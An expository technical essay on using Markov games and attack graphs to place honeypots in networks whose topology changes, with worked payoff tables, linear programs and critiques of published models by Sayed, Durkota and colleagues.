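# Markov games for defending networks whose topology changes: attack graphs as states

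## Attack graphs, Markov games and networks whose connections change

Researchers use Markov games to plan the defence of a computer network whose connections change while an intruder is trying to cross it. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is played in stages. The current state determines the payoffs, and a probability rule determines the next state. Here the state is the network's attack graph, a directed graph of the moves open to an intruder. When a host leaves or a link breaks, the attack graph changes and the game moves to a new state. The defender usually has a few decoys and must balance placing them for the current network against placing them for the network it may become. *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) addresses this trade-off for military networks whose members move about.

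### Attack graphs

A list of a network's vulnerabilities does not show what an intruder can do by exploiting several in sequence. According to NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*, how far an intruder can get from a given starting point depends on the topology, the placement of firewalls, routers and switches, and the weaknesses of hosts and protocols. An attack graph combines all of these. Its nodes are hosts or privileges (what the intruder has gained, such as the right to run programs on a machine), and its edges are exploits that let the intruder move from one node to another. An attack path is a route from an entry node, where the intruder gets in, to a target node, which the defender most wants to protect.

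*An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* gives an example with three machines, in which an attacker at machine 0 wants access to machine 2. On one path, the attacker first uses a flaw in machine 1's remote log-in service to run code there as an ordinary user. From machine 1, the attacker then uses a flaw in machine 2's file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted hosts, so that machine 2 accepts commands from machine 1 without a password. Removing machine 1 from the network removes this path, although the flaw in machine 2 remains.

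Because some attack steps need several things at once, the widely used tool MulVAL gives facts, exploits and privileges separate nodes. *Challenges for Security Assessment of Enterprises in the IoT Era* (2019) explains that an exploit is an AND node, which needs every fact and privilege leading into it, while a privilege is an OR node, which needs only one of the exploits leading into it. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues give a small numerical example in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*. To exploit a firewall, the attacker must be able to reach it and the firewall must be vulnerable (AND). The attempt costs 5 units and works with probability 0.27, and success opens the internal network, which is worth 100. An email carrying malware would open the same network (OR), at a cost of 2 and with probability 0.23.

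Sayed and colleagues drop most of this detail. Their nodes are hosts, and all are OR nodes, on the ground that each attacker works alone towards a particular target. This allows them to describe an attack as a path, whereas with AND nodes an attack is a set of branches that have to meet. The simplified graph can no longer represent an exploit that needs footholds on two machines, but it reduces the attacker's options to a list of routes, which is convenient for a game.

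Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, cites a survey that found over 90 definitions of attack graphs and attack trees in more than 180 studies. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes the original attack graphs, which Phillips and Swiler introduced in 1998. Each node represented a whole situation: the condition of the host, the attacker's level of access and the effects of the attack so far. Such graphs grow very fast, because 20 independent yes-or-no facts allow about a million situations. Ou, Boyer and McQueen avoided this growth in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* by using logical attack graphs, in which each node is a single fact.

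MulVAL builds such graphs by deduction. A scanner such as Nessus or OpenVAS reports each host's configuration and known flaws, the US government's National Vulnerability Database supplies the known exploits, and the firewall rules determine which machines can communicate. MulVAL turns these data into logical statements and derives the paths from the starting position to the attacker's goal. According to *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019), it runs in polynomial time and can handle thousands of hosts. For Active Directory, the Microsoft service that manages accounts and permissions in most large companies, SharpHound collects the data and BloodHound draws the graph.

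An attack graph's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the scan. Sommestad and Sandström fed MulVAL with data from the scanner Nexpose and compared its predictions with the results of attacks by people. The attackers compromised 29% of the hosts that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise. Most game models assume that the attack graph is correct, which looks like a strong assumption given this finding.

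### Lateral movement and honeypots

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one compromised host or account to the next on the way to a target. In Active Directory, it often relies on passwords left in computers' memory. When a user logs in to a Windows computer, its memory may keep the password or a scrambled form of it, and an intruder who controls the computer can steal it and act as that user. If a senior administrator logs in even once to a badly protected workstation, an intruder there can gain top-level access. Ngo cites a 2025 finding that about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and resources.

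A honeypot is a monitored decoy with no legitimate use, so any contact with it signals an intruder. As Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, it also makes attackers spend effort telling real targets from fake ones. Believable honeypots are expensive to set up and maintain. Simple ones, which only imitate particular services, are easier to run but also easier to recognise. A defender will therefore have few believable ones, and their placement matters a lot.

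Leaving honeypots in fixed positions fails against an attacker who has scouted the network well enough to work out where they are. Ngo models two extremes. An attacker who cannot tell a honeypot from a real node picks one of the shortest paths at random, and the defender does well by covering as many of those paths as possible. An attacker who sees every honeypot goes around them, so they achieve nothing unless they block every path from the entry node to the target. Other models fall between these extremes. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), the attackers know the topology and the vulnerabilities but not the exact positions of the honeypots. The attackers modeled by Durkota and colleagues even know the number and types of honeypots, but not which hosts are fake. In these models, the defender's remaining advantage is that the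 attacker does not know the exact locations, and a placement that never changes will eventually reveal them.

### Zero-sum games and mixed strategies

The remedy in game theory is to randomise. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs describes both sides. Suppose that two routes lead into a network, route A to a host worth 6 and route B to a host worth 3, and that the defender has one honeypot. If the attacker runs into it, the defender loses nothing; otherwise the defender loses the value of the host. The payoffs to the defender are:

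| | Attacker takes A | Attacker takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot on A | 0 | −3 |
| Honeypot on B | −6 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single action, such as always guarding A. An attacker who finds that out takes B, and the defender loses 3 every time. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the defender guards A with probability p, the expected payoff is −6(1 − p) against an attacker on A and −3p against an attacker on B. Both equal −2 at p = 2/3. The defender then loses 2 on average instead of 3, whichever route the attacker picks, even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret.

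By the same reasoning, the attacker's best strategy is to attack A only one time in three. A is the richer target, but it is also better guarded. The value of the game is −2, the defender's expected payoff when both sides play optimally. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* treats this result, the minimax theorem, as the foundation of the subject.

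If route B breaks, only A is left, so the defender should always place the honeypot there, and the value rises from −2 to 0. A defender who kept the old two-thirds mixture would leave A open a third of the time and still lose 2 on average.

### Why the attack graph changes

Military networks in the field are the standard example of a changing topology. Sayed and colleagues note that if all the nodes travel in the same direction at the same speed, they stay in contact and the attack graph stays the same. When a node leaves for another task, the graph loses that node's edges and every attack path through it. Ad hoc networks in general, where devices connect directly to one another without fixed infrastructure, have the same problem. Hosts also drop out of ordinary networks because of hardware failure, maintenance, upgrades or decommissioning. Patching can delete an edge without removing the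 host.

In Active Directory, the attack graph changes as users log in and out. A log-in adds an edge from the computer to the user's account (BloodHound labels it HasSession), and logging off removes it. Ngo gives the example of a top-level administrator who uses one computer regularly and another only when needed. A scan on a typical day captures only the regular log-in, so an intruder willing to wait for the rare one can evade a defence that relies on the scan. Ngo also found that the best honeypot plan for a static graph performed poorly once the graph began to change. Ngo therefore uses one placement that does well across many snapshots, whereas a Markov game lets the placement change with the graph.

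Defenders sometimes change a network deliberately. In moving target defence, they rearrange a system so that what an intruder has learned about it goes out of date. They can change network addresses and topology, or move virtual machines. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the shell game, in which the operator moves the cups until the player loses track of the pea. The survey lists cloud services and software-defined networks among the areas of application. In both, an operator can change how machines are connected by changing settings. Because a player chooses these changes, the game differs from one in which a connection is lost when a radio drops out of range.

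*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) observes that attack-graph generators work in batches, from a snapshot of vulnerability data and network configuration. They were not designed for defending a changing network, which requires a collection of such snapshots and some idea of which is likely to come next.

### Markov games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, supplied the mathematics for this long before anyone had a network to defend. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Raghavan offers a helpful picture: two players face one of several payoff tables at each stage, and which table they face depends on the previous table and on the entry they selected in it. Written out for network defence, a Markov game has these parts:

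- a finite set of states, each of them an attack graph;
- for each state s, a set of actions for the defender (honeypot placements, say) and a set for the attacker (the attack paths that exist in that graph);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, d, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the defender plays d and the attacker plays a in state s;
- payoffs R(s, d, a) to the defender, with −R going to the attacker if the game is zero-sum;
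- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a payoff shrinks for each stage of delay.

At every stage, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. They receive their payoffs, and the game then moves at random to its next state. The defender tries to maximize the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the defender's payoff at stage t. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 two stages ahead counts as a loss of 8.1 today. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and actions.

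Shapley's original games had a positive chance of ending at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*) rather than a discount factor. A constant chance of ending has the same effect as discounting. If play continues with probability γ each time, it reaches stage t with probability γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to stage t. γ can therefore represent either a defender's impatience or the chance that the contest continues. Shapley proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

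The two routes above make a Markov game with two states. Both routes exist in the first state, and only A is left in the second because B has broken. If B breaks with probability 0.1 per stage whatever the players do, the game moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. Transitions that do not depend on the players' actions are called uncontrolled, and Sayed and colleagues assume them throughout.

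Markov games include two older models as special cases. A Markov game with only one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of someone who acts repeatedly in a changing situation without an opponent. A defender also faces a Markov decision process whenever the attacker sticks to one stationary strategy, because the attacker's behaviour is then part of the environment. A Markov game with only one state is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same payoff table every round. A repeated game would be enough to model a network that never changes.

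### Two meanings of "state"

Papers on attack graphs use the word "state" in two senses that are easy to confuse. For Sayed and colleagues, the state is the current attack graph and does not include the attacker's position. The attacker chooses a whole path at once, the stage ends, and the next state depends on which node, if any, has left the network.

In Durkota and colleagues' model, the attack graph is fixed once the defender has added the honeypots, and the state is how far the attacker has got: which facts the attacker has made true, which types of host the attack has touched, and which actions are still worth trying. Each step is one attempted exploit. With probability h, the attacker touches a honeypot and the attack ends. Otherwise the exploit succeeds or fails, with overall probabilities p(1 − h) and (1 − p)(1 − h), where p is its chance of success when no honeypot interferes. Because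 the defender moves only once, at the start, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process rather than a Markov game. This use of "state" is close to that in the early attack graphs of the 1990s. *ATAG* (2025) still lists "state" graphs as a separate type, whose nodes represent the condition of the network after an exploit.

The choice of state affects the size of the problem as well as the vocabulary. If machine 1 in the three-machine example can leave for good, a model whose state is the attack graph has two states, with machine 1 and without it. A model whose state is the attacker's furthest position has three. A model that tracks both has five, because one of the six combinations puts the attacker on a machine that has gone.

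## The game on one fixed attack graph

The attack graph stays fixed within each stage of the Markov game, and the two players play an ordinary zero-sum game called the stage game. Sayed and colleagues define it in their 2023 paper on tactical networks. The Markov game adds up the payoffs of these stage games, so an odd choice of payoffs affects every result that depends on them.

### Moves and payoffs

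The defender places up to H honeypots on the edges of the attack graph. A honeypot on the edge from node u to node v is a fake vulnerability that seems to lead from u to v, and an attacker who takes that edge encounters it. The attacker chooses one path from an entry node to a target. Both players know the graph, the node values and the costs, but neither sees the other's choice in advance.

If the defender plays placement d and the attacker plays path a, the defender receives

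R(d, a) = Cap · K − Esc · F − C_d · |d| + C_a · |a|

and the attacker receives the negative of this. The terms are:

- **Capture.** K is the total value of the nodes on the path that the attacker enters through a honeypot edge, and Cap is the defender's reward per unit of value.
- **Escape.** F is the total value of the other nodes on the path, and Esc is the defender's loss per unit of value.
- **Honeypot cost.** The defender pays C_d for each of the |d| honeypots. Without this term, the defender would always use the whole budget.
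- **Path cost.** The attacker pays C_a for each of the |a| nodes on the path, because an attacker who makes more moves is easier to notice. In a zero-sum game this cost counts as a gain for the defender, whether or not a real defender would care about it.

The formula has no term for a failed exploit, so every step of the attack succeeds. A honeypot does not end the attack either. K and F cover the whole path, and an attacker caught halfway still reaches the target and does the damage there. This considerably affects where the honeypots go.

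### The linear program

A mixed strategy for the defender gives each placement d a probability x_d. Against path a, the expected payoff is the sum of x_d · R(d, a) over all placements. An attacker who knows the probabilities will take the path on which this sum is lowest, so the defender wants the lowest sum to be as high as possible. With one extra unknown, V, this becomes a linear program:

- maximise V
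- subject to Σ x_d · R(d, a) ≥ V for every attack path a,
- with Σ x_d = 1 and every x_d ≥ 0.

Each constraint keeps V at or below the payoff on one path. For a given mixture, the largest V that satisfies every constraint is therefore the payoff on the attacker's best path, and maximising V over all mixtures finds the one with the best worst case. Checking single paths is enough because mixing paths gives an average of their payoffs, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

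The attacker solves the dual of this problem, choosing path probabilities that minimize the defender's highest expected payoff from any placement. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two problems have the same optimum, which is the value of the game. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The defender always has an optimal mixture that uses no more placements than there are attack paths. This mixture is therefore often small even when there are very many possible placements, whose number grows quickly with the network and the budget. Sayed and colleagues (2026) found that equilibria typically mixed three to five placements in their data set, which was built from networks of 8 to 25 nodes.

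### The five-node example

The 2026 paper also prints an instance small enough to solve by hand. The attacker enters at node 0, nodes 1 and 2 are intermediate, and nodes 3 and 4 are targets. The edges are 0→1, 0→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 2→4. Node 1 is worth 20, node 2 is worth 30 and each target is worth 100. The defender has one honeypot, with Cap = 10, Esc = 5, C_d = 2 and C_a = 3. (The 30 and the 3 follow from the printed payoffs; with them, the formula reproduces all fifteen.)

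| Honeypot on | Path 0→1→3 | Path 0→2→3 | Path 0→2→4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1 | −293 | −643 | −643 |
| 0→2 | −593 | −193 | −193 |
| 1→3 | 907 | −643 | −643 |
| 2→3 | −593 | 857 | −643 |
| 2→4 | −593 | −643 | 857 |

If the defender puts a honeypot on 1→3 and the attacker takes the path 0→1→3, the defender's payoff is 907. The attacker gets into node 1 freely, which subtracts 5 × 20 = 100, and then hits the honeypot on the way into node 3, which adds 10 × 100 = 1,000. Deploying the honeypot subtracts 2, and the three-node path adds 9. If the honeypot is on an edge away from this path, node 3 subtracts 500 instead of adding 1,000, and the payoff is −593. Deploying no honeypot would save 2 and give −591 or −641, depending on the attacker's path, so going without one is never worthwhile on this graph.

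**Full graph.** Suppose that the defender uses only the three edges into the targets, with probability p on 1→3, q on 2→3 and r on 2→4. Each path contains exactly one of these edges, and a honeypot on it improves the payoff by 1,500. The expected payoffs are:

- −593 + 1500p on path 0→1→3,
- −643 + 1500q on path 0→2→3,
- −643 + 1500r on path 0→2→4.

The best mixture makes all three equal to V, because otherwise the defender could gain by moving probability to the worst-defended path. So p = (V + 593)/1500 and q = r = (V + 643)/1500. The three probabilities add up to 1, so 3V + 1879 = 1500 and V = −379/3 ≈ −126.3. This gives p ≈ 0.311 and q = r ≈ 0.344.

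Including the two edges left out, 0→1 and 0→2, would not have helped the defender. If the attacker takes each path a third of the time, the defender averages −126.3 with a honeypot on any of the three target edges, −326.3 with one on 0→2, and −526.3 with one on 0→1. The attacker can therefore hold the defender to −126.3. The defender's mixture guarantees the same value, so both strategies are optimal.

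**With node 1 gone**, the edges 0→1 and 1→3 disappear, and only the two paths through node 2 are left. Placing the honeypot on 2→3 or 2→4 with equal probability gives the defender (857 − 643)/2 = 107 on both paths, while placing it on 0→2 gives −193, so the value is 107. The printed instance has the same value but lists a strategy of 0.35 on 2→3 and 0.65 on 2→4. That strategy cannot be right, because an attacker who knew those probabilities would take 0→2→3 and hold the defender to −118.

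**Node 2 gone.** The only path is now 0→1→3. The defender puts the honeypot on 1→3 every time, and the value is 907.

### Why the honeypots sit beside the targets

The equilibrium never places the single honeypot on edge 0→2, even though that edge lies on two of the three paths in the full graph. A hit there earns the defender 300, but the attacker then continues to a target and the defender loses 500. A hit on the last edge earns 1,000, and no further loss follows. Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use the same payoffs on a fixed graph in *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* and notice the same tendency. The defender favours locations close to the targets, which is little help when the attacker finds another way in.

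Most other models, including Ngo's, end the attack at the honeypot. If the five-node example did the same, with the path cost unchanged, a honeypot on 0→2 would be worth 307 against both paths through node 2. The defender's best plan, which never used 0→2 before, would now use it with probability s and 1→3 otherwise, and would no longer use 2→3 or 2→4. Setting −643 + 950s equal to −593 + 1500(1 − s) gives s ≈ 0.633 and a value of about −42.

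An older game points the same way. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, written with drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean in mind, an inspector watches one edge of a network, an evader picks a path, and only detection counts. If inspection never fails, the best plan on the five-node graph is to watch 0→2 half the time and 1→3 the other half, which catches half of all intruders. The equilibrium under the payoffs of Sayed and colleagues catches a third. (The paper also shows that network-flow methods can solve the interdiction game without listing every path.)

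Durkota and colleagues also end the attack at the honeypot, and their results show the advantage of guarding the junction on a more realistic network. The network has a server, a VPN gateway for remote access, a firewall, a database and groups of workstations. The defender adds honeypots by copying existing hosts. An attacker who targets a type of host picks one of that type at random, so if the defender copies the only server once, the attacker has a one-in-two chance of hitting the honeypot. The first honeypot copies the server and the second copies the VPN gateway. Only the third copies the database, although the database is worth 5,000 and the server 2,500, because the server is a bottleneck and guarding it partly guards the database behind it. A short companion paper by Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2015), *Game-Theoretic Algorithms for Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack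 Graphs*, reports an expected loss of 1,973 without honeypots, 1,524 with one, 1,085 with two and 617 with six. A seventh raises the loss to 635 because it costs more than it saves.

The right treatment depends on what the defender does after the alarm. If the defender removes the intruder, the attack ends there and the junction is the better place. If the defender only watches, to study the intruder, the attack continues, but the defender seems to have little reason to let a watched intruder reach a target.

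### An attacker who can stay out

The attacker in the 2023 game is "persistent" and cannot back off, which explains the positive values. When node 2 is gone, the attacker takes the only path, which leads to a honeypot that is certain to be there, and loses 907.

If the attacker can also stay out, the defender's payoff when it does so is −2 with a honeypot and 0 without one. Suppose node 2 is gone and the defender deploys the honeypot with probability h. The defender's expected payoff is −2h if the attacker stays out and −591 + 1498h if it attacks. These are equal at h = 0.394, which gives the game a value of −0.8 instead of 907. With node 1 gone, the same calculation gives h ≈ 0.855 and a value of −1.7 instead of 107. The full graph keeps its value of −126.3 because the attacker expects to gain by attacking there.

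The large differences between the three graphs arise mostly because the attacker must attack even at a loss. In the original game, the defender's position improves by 1,033 when node 2 leaves. If the attacker can stay out, it improves by about 126, which is the loss the defender no longer takes. A Markov game that uses the original values will exaggerate how much the defender gains when a host leaves. Durkota and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their attacker stop at any time.

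### The numbers that go in

Sayed and colleagues draw the values of intermediate nodes at random between 10 and 50 in their simulations, and they treat Cap and Esc as adjustable settings. The ratio between these two settings matters. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* gives capture and escape equal weight. The defender gains a node's value minus the cost of the honeypot by intercepting the attacker there, and loses the node's value by missing the attacker. With equal weights in the five-node example (Cap = Esc = 5), the value of the full graph falls from −126 to −293, but the mixture barely changes, to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35.

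Under the original weights, doubling the value of node 4 to 200 leaves the probability of a honeypot on 2→4 at about 0.34. Losing a more valuable target does the defender more harm, but catching an attacker on the way to it also brings a larger reward, and with these weights the two effects almost cancel. The attacker's strategy changes instead, with node 4 chosen one time in five rather than one in three. With equal weights, the same doubling raises the honeypot's probability on 2→4 from 0.35 to 0.41. To decide how heavily to guard a valuable host, a defender would therefore need a good estimate of what a capture is worth relative to a loss, which is hard to measure.

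Durkota and colleagues tested how such errors affect the defender in their own game. With six honeypots and errors of up to 30% in every action cost, success probability and reward, the defender's choice was about 17% worse than it could have been. Errors in the success probabilities caused most of the loss. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, found the same in a related game, where a 20% error in those probabilities reduced the defender's expected utility by 25%, while the same error in costs or rewards reduced it by only 5%. The stage game of Sayed and colleagues has no success probabilities, which in effect sets them all to 1. This is a large assumption about the inputs that mattered most in these tests.

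### A graph with a hidden edge

The game assumes that both players know the whole attack graph, but scanners miss some exploits. Suppose the five-node network has an extra exploit from node 1 to node 4 that only the attacker knows about. The defender plays the equilibrium strategy for the known graph, so it never puts a honeypot on 1→4. The attacker then takes 0→1→4 every time, and the defender gets −593 instead of the −126 guaranteed on the known graph. A defender who knew about the exploit would spread the honeypot over four edges and get −243.

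*Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* runs this test on a network of 20 nodes and 22 edges, adding one unknown exploit at a time. With no unknown exploit, the attacker's expected reward against the equilibrium placement is 153. The worst single exploit raises it to about 400, and each of the ten worst at least doubles it. These exploits open several new paths or provide a shortcut close to a target. Some other exploits make no difference. Sayed and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no extra honeypots. They raised the values of the nodes around the most dangerous locations and solved the game again, which moved honeypots towards nodes shared by several paths. This caught more attackers, though the gain was smaller when the defender already had plenty of honeypots.

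### A path chosen in advance

The attacker in the stage game commits to a whole path, whereas a real intruder whose first exploit fails will try another. This simplification doesn't affect the result in the five-node example, because every exploit works and the equilibrium puts honeypots only on the last edges, so the attacker learns nothing useful before reaching them.

Once exploits can fail, the order of attempts matters. In Durkota and colleagues' example, a firewall exploit (cost 5, success probability 0.27) and a malware email (cost 2, probability 0.23) open the same internal network, which contains a database worth 1,000. From inside, the attacker can try a remote exploit that costs 5 and works with probability 0.45. If it fails, building a password dictionary for 11 and then guessing passwords is worth 190 on average. The attack from inside is therefore worth 0.45 × 1000 − 5 + 0.55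 × 190, or about 550. Getting in also earns 100, which brings the total to about 650. The firewall exploit alone is then worth 0.27 × 650 − 5, or about 170. Starting with the email is worth 0.23 × 650 + 0.77 × 170 − 2, or about 279, because an attacker whose email fails can still try the firewall.

The attacker's plan depends on what has failed so far, so a fixed path could not represent it. But finding the attacker's best plan is itself a hard computational problem. The defender in this model chooses a single placement rather than a mixture of placements. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds.

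### Uncertain and imperfect attackers

Researchers studied honeypot games before adding attack graphs to them. In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (Pibil, Lisy and colleagues, 2012), the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot looks, and the attacker can probe several machines before attacking one. This game also reduces to linear programs.

*Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) adds attackers who are unsure which real hosts the network contains. It studies a television company's network, simplified from one that the Swedish Defence Research Agency used in its 2012 exercises. One workstation offers an attractive route to the studio computer. The defender's strategy, which covers every network the attacker thinks possible, often adds a fake copy of this workstation where no real one exists.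 An attacker who sees only one such workstation therefore believes there is a 0.65 probability that it is a honeypot and leaves it alone, even when it is real. This bluff is impossible in the stage game of Sayed and colleagues because its attacker already knows every real host.

In the same paper, Durkota and colleagues asked 45 people, among them security company staff and attendees of a malware seminar, to play a simplified version of the game as defenders and as attackers. Against an attacker who responds optimally, the game-theoretic defence scored −207 and the respondents' defences averaged −285. Against the average human attacker, the game-theoretic defence did worst, scoring −189, compared with −167 for the respondents' defences and −162 for a uniformly random defence. The equilibrium protects against the worst-case attacker, and the human attackers played less well than that. The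 researchers suggest starting with the average human defence and switching to the equilibrium as attackers adapt. For further work, they propose a model with a set of possible network changes, in which the defender also keeps down the cost of reconfiguring honeypots.

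## Turning topology changes into states and transition probabilities

A Markov game on attack graphs needs a list of the graphs that may occur and the probability of moving from one to another. Sayed and colleagues derive both by removing nodes from one starting graph. Their example is a tree of seven nodes, in which node 1 is the entry and nodes 5 and 7 are targets. Three attack paths lead to node 5 and one leads to node 7. Nodes 4 and 6 will probably leave, and once both are gone, only two paths remain, both to node 5. A defender who expects this can plan for those two paths from the start.

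### From one graph to many

The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove one node, along with every edge into or out of it.
2. List the honeypot placements and attack paths that still exist.
3. Compute the payoff for each pair of placement and path, which gives the stage game of the new graph.
4. Repeat from each new graph, up to a chosen number of removals.

In the five-node example, either intermediate node can leave. If both leave, the attacker has no path, so there is no stage game to solve. Sayed and colleagues exclude such cases from their 2026 data set. The three remaining states are the full graph, the graph without node 1 and the graph without node 2.

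The graph stops changing once it reaches a terminal state, and the players then keep receiving the payoffs of the same stage game. In the 2023 simulations, the limit is two removals. If the network has an even chance of staying the same at each stage, two removals take four stages on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff four stages ahead still has a weight of 0.66, so payoffs after the second removal still matter.

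Both players see every change as it happens. Because the transitions are uncontrolled, an attacker cannot bring one about by jamming a radio.

### Why nodes only leave

The 2023 model doesn't let nodes join the network or new links form. Sayed and colleagues argue that a defender can hardly foresee which connections movement will create, and they say they omit these changes "without loss of generality".

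The omission can make the future look better for the defender than it is. Removing a node never lowers a stage game's value for the defender, because the attacker loses options and the defender loses only placements that would no longer catch anyone. In the five-node example, the value of −126 rises whichever intermediate node leaves. But real movement can also bring two hosts into range of each other and open a path. A new path from node 1 to node 4 would lower the value to −243. A returning node would cancel the defender's gain from its departure, but in this model no node comes back. The assumption suits Active Directory even less, because every log-in there adds an edge.

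Models of mobile networks often let links appear and disappear. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021) describes edge-Markovian graphs, in which an absent link appears with probability p at each step and an existing link disappears with probability q, independently of all other links. The 2023 model is closer to the case p = 0, except that when a node leaves, all its links disappear at once. Including new links can require many states, since the five links in the five-node example can be on or off in 32 combinations. However, these combinations produce only eight different sets of open attack paths, so a defender could merge many of them.

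### Two formulas for the transition probabilities

When node u leaves, the game moves from state s to state s′. The 2023 model gives this move the probability

p(s, s′) = 1 − (v(u) / v_max) × (δ(u) / δ_max)

where v(u) is the node's value, v_max is the highest value in the network, δ(u) is the node's number of links, and δ_max is the highest number of links of any node. The reasoning is that valuable and central nodes are less likely to abandon the group. A separate parameter μ is the probability that nothing changes, and the probabilities of all the departures must add up to 1 − μ.

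The formula's values can serve only as weights, which have to be scaled down to a total of 1 − μ. In the five-node example, v_max is 100 (the targets) and δ_max is 3 (node 2). Node 1 is worth 20 and has two links, which gives 1 − 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.867. Node 2 is worth 30 and has three links, which gives 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.70. These values add up to 1.567. With μ = 0.5, scaling them means that node 1 leaves with probability 0.5 × 0.867/1.567 = 0.277 and node 2 with probability 0.223.

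In 2026, Sayed and colleagues restated the rule as 1 minus the node's degree centrality, leaving out the node's value. Degree centrality is normally a node's number of links divided by the number of other nodes, which gives 2/4 for node 1 and 3/4 for node 2.

| | Node 1 leaves | Node 2 leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula, raw | 0.867 | 0.700 | 1.567 |
| 2023 formula, scaled (μ = 0.5) | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
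| 2026 formula, raw | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2026 formula, scaled (μ = 0.5) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

Node 1 is twice as likely to leave as node 2 under the 2026 formula, but only 1.24 times as likely under the 2023 formula. The two formulas therefore describe different games, although the later paper presents its formula as the original model's.

The 2023 formula gives nodes similar probabilities of leaving when all those that may leave are worth much less than the targets. With intermediate nodes worth 10 to 50 and targets worth 100, every raw figure lies between 0.5 and 1, so no node can be more than twice as likely to leave as another. For example, if 14 nodes can leave, one might be worth 50 and have the most links in the network, while the other 13 are worth 30 and have half as many links. With μ = 0.5, the first leaves with probability 0.022 per stage and each of the others with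 probability 0.037. If all 14 were equally likely to leave, each would have a probability of 0.036. The 2026 formula has a similar weakness in large, sparse networks, where every node has links to only a small share of the others.

Scaling also makes each remaining node more likely to leave as the network shrinks, because the total stays at 1 − μ. Node 2 leaves with probability 0.223 while node 1 is present and 0.5 once node 1 has gone, although nothing about node 2 has changed. Giving each node its own fixed probability would avoid this, but two nodes could then leave in the same stage, which would happen 6% of the time with probabilities of 0.277 and 0.223.

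More fundamentally, neither formula accounts for movement. Sayed and colleagues say that the defender builds the transition model from the nodes' expected movement patterns, but a node's value and number of links are poor substitutes for those patterns. For example, a scout vehicle may be valuable and well connected but still have to leave the network to do its job.

### Counting the states

The main example in the 2023 simulations is a 20-node network with three entry nodes and three targets. Its full state space, in which any intermediate node can leave, has 272 states. A compact version that includes only the departures of nodes on attack paths has 19 states and runs faster.

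Dropping nodes that lie on no attack path is sound in principle, because their departure doesn't change the paths or the payoffs, and therefore leaves the stage game the same. Such nodes account for 964 of the 1,524 departures in the 2026 test set. But new links must be impossible, because a new link could put a dropped node on a path. The probability of the dropped departures must also be assigned to "no change" and not to the remaining departures.

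The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that 14 nodes are equally likely to leave, six of them are on attack paths, and μ = 0.5. The chance that one of the six leaves in a given stage is 0.5 × 6/14, or about 0.21. If the compact model keeps μ at 0.5 and divides the rest among the six, that chance rises to 0.5. Sayed and colleagues report that the starting state has a different value in the two versions, which they attribute to the different numbers of states. An exact reduction would have left the value unchanged, so the compact version is a different game. Besides the scaling, the limit of two removals may contribute to the difference, because in the full version the departure of a node that is not on an attack path uses up one of the two.

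The paper does not explain the figure of 272, but it equals 17 × 16, the number of ways to remove two of 17 nodes one after the other. If that is where it comes from, each pair counts twice, once for each order. Both orders leave the same attack graph, and a state is an attack graph, so they should be one state, which would leave 136 states with two nodes missing. Merging the orders removes a larger share of states as more nodes leave, because three removals can happen in six orders and four in 24. The state would need to record the order only if it helped to predict the next departure. If moving a honeypot costs money, the state needs to include the honeypots' current positions as well as the attack graph.

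The states can be merged further. The attacker in the 20-node example has four paths, two through nodes 5, 11 and 15 (the first branch) and two through nodes 6, 12 and 16 (the second). Losing node 5, 11 or 15 closes the first branch, and the stage game is the same whichever of them is lost. The network therefore has only three stage games: both branches open, only the first open, and only the second open. Replacing the 19 states with one state for each of these games and one for no paths would be exact if the chance of losing the second branch did not depend on which node had closed the first. Under the 2023 formula, that chance depends slightly on the node, because each departure changes the number of links its neighbours have.

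### Does real movement have the Markov property?

Because transition probabilities depend on the current state and not on earlier ones, a network that has kept its topology for an hour is as likely to change in the next stage as one that has just changed. This assumption does not fit scheduled changes, such as those caused by a patrol ordered to leave at noon, because their probability depends on the time.

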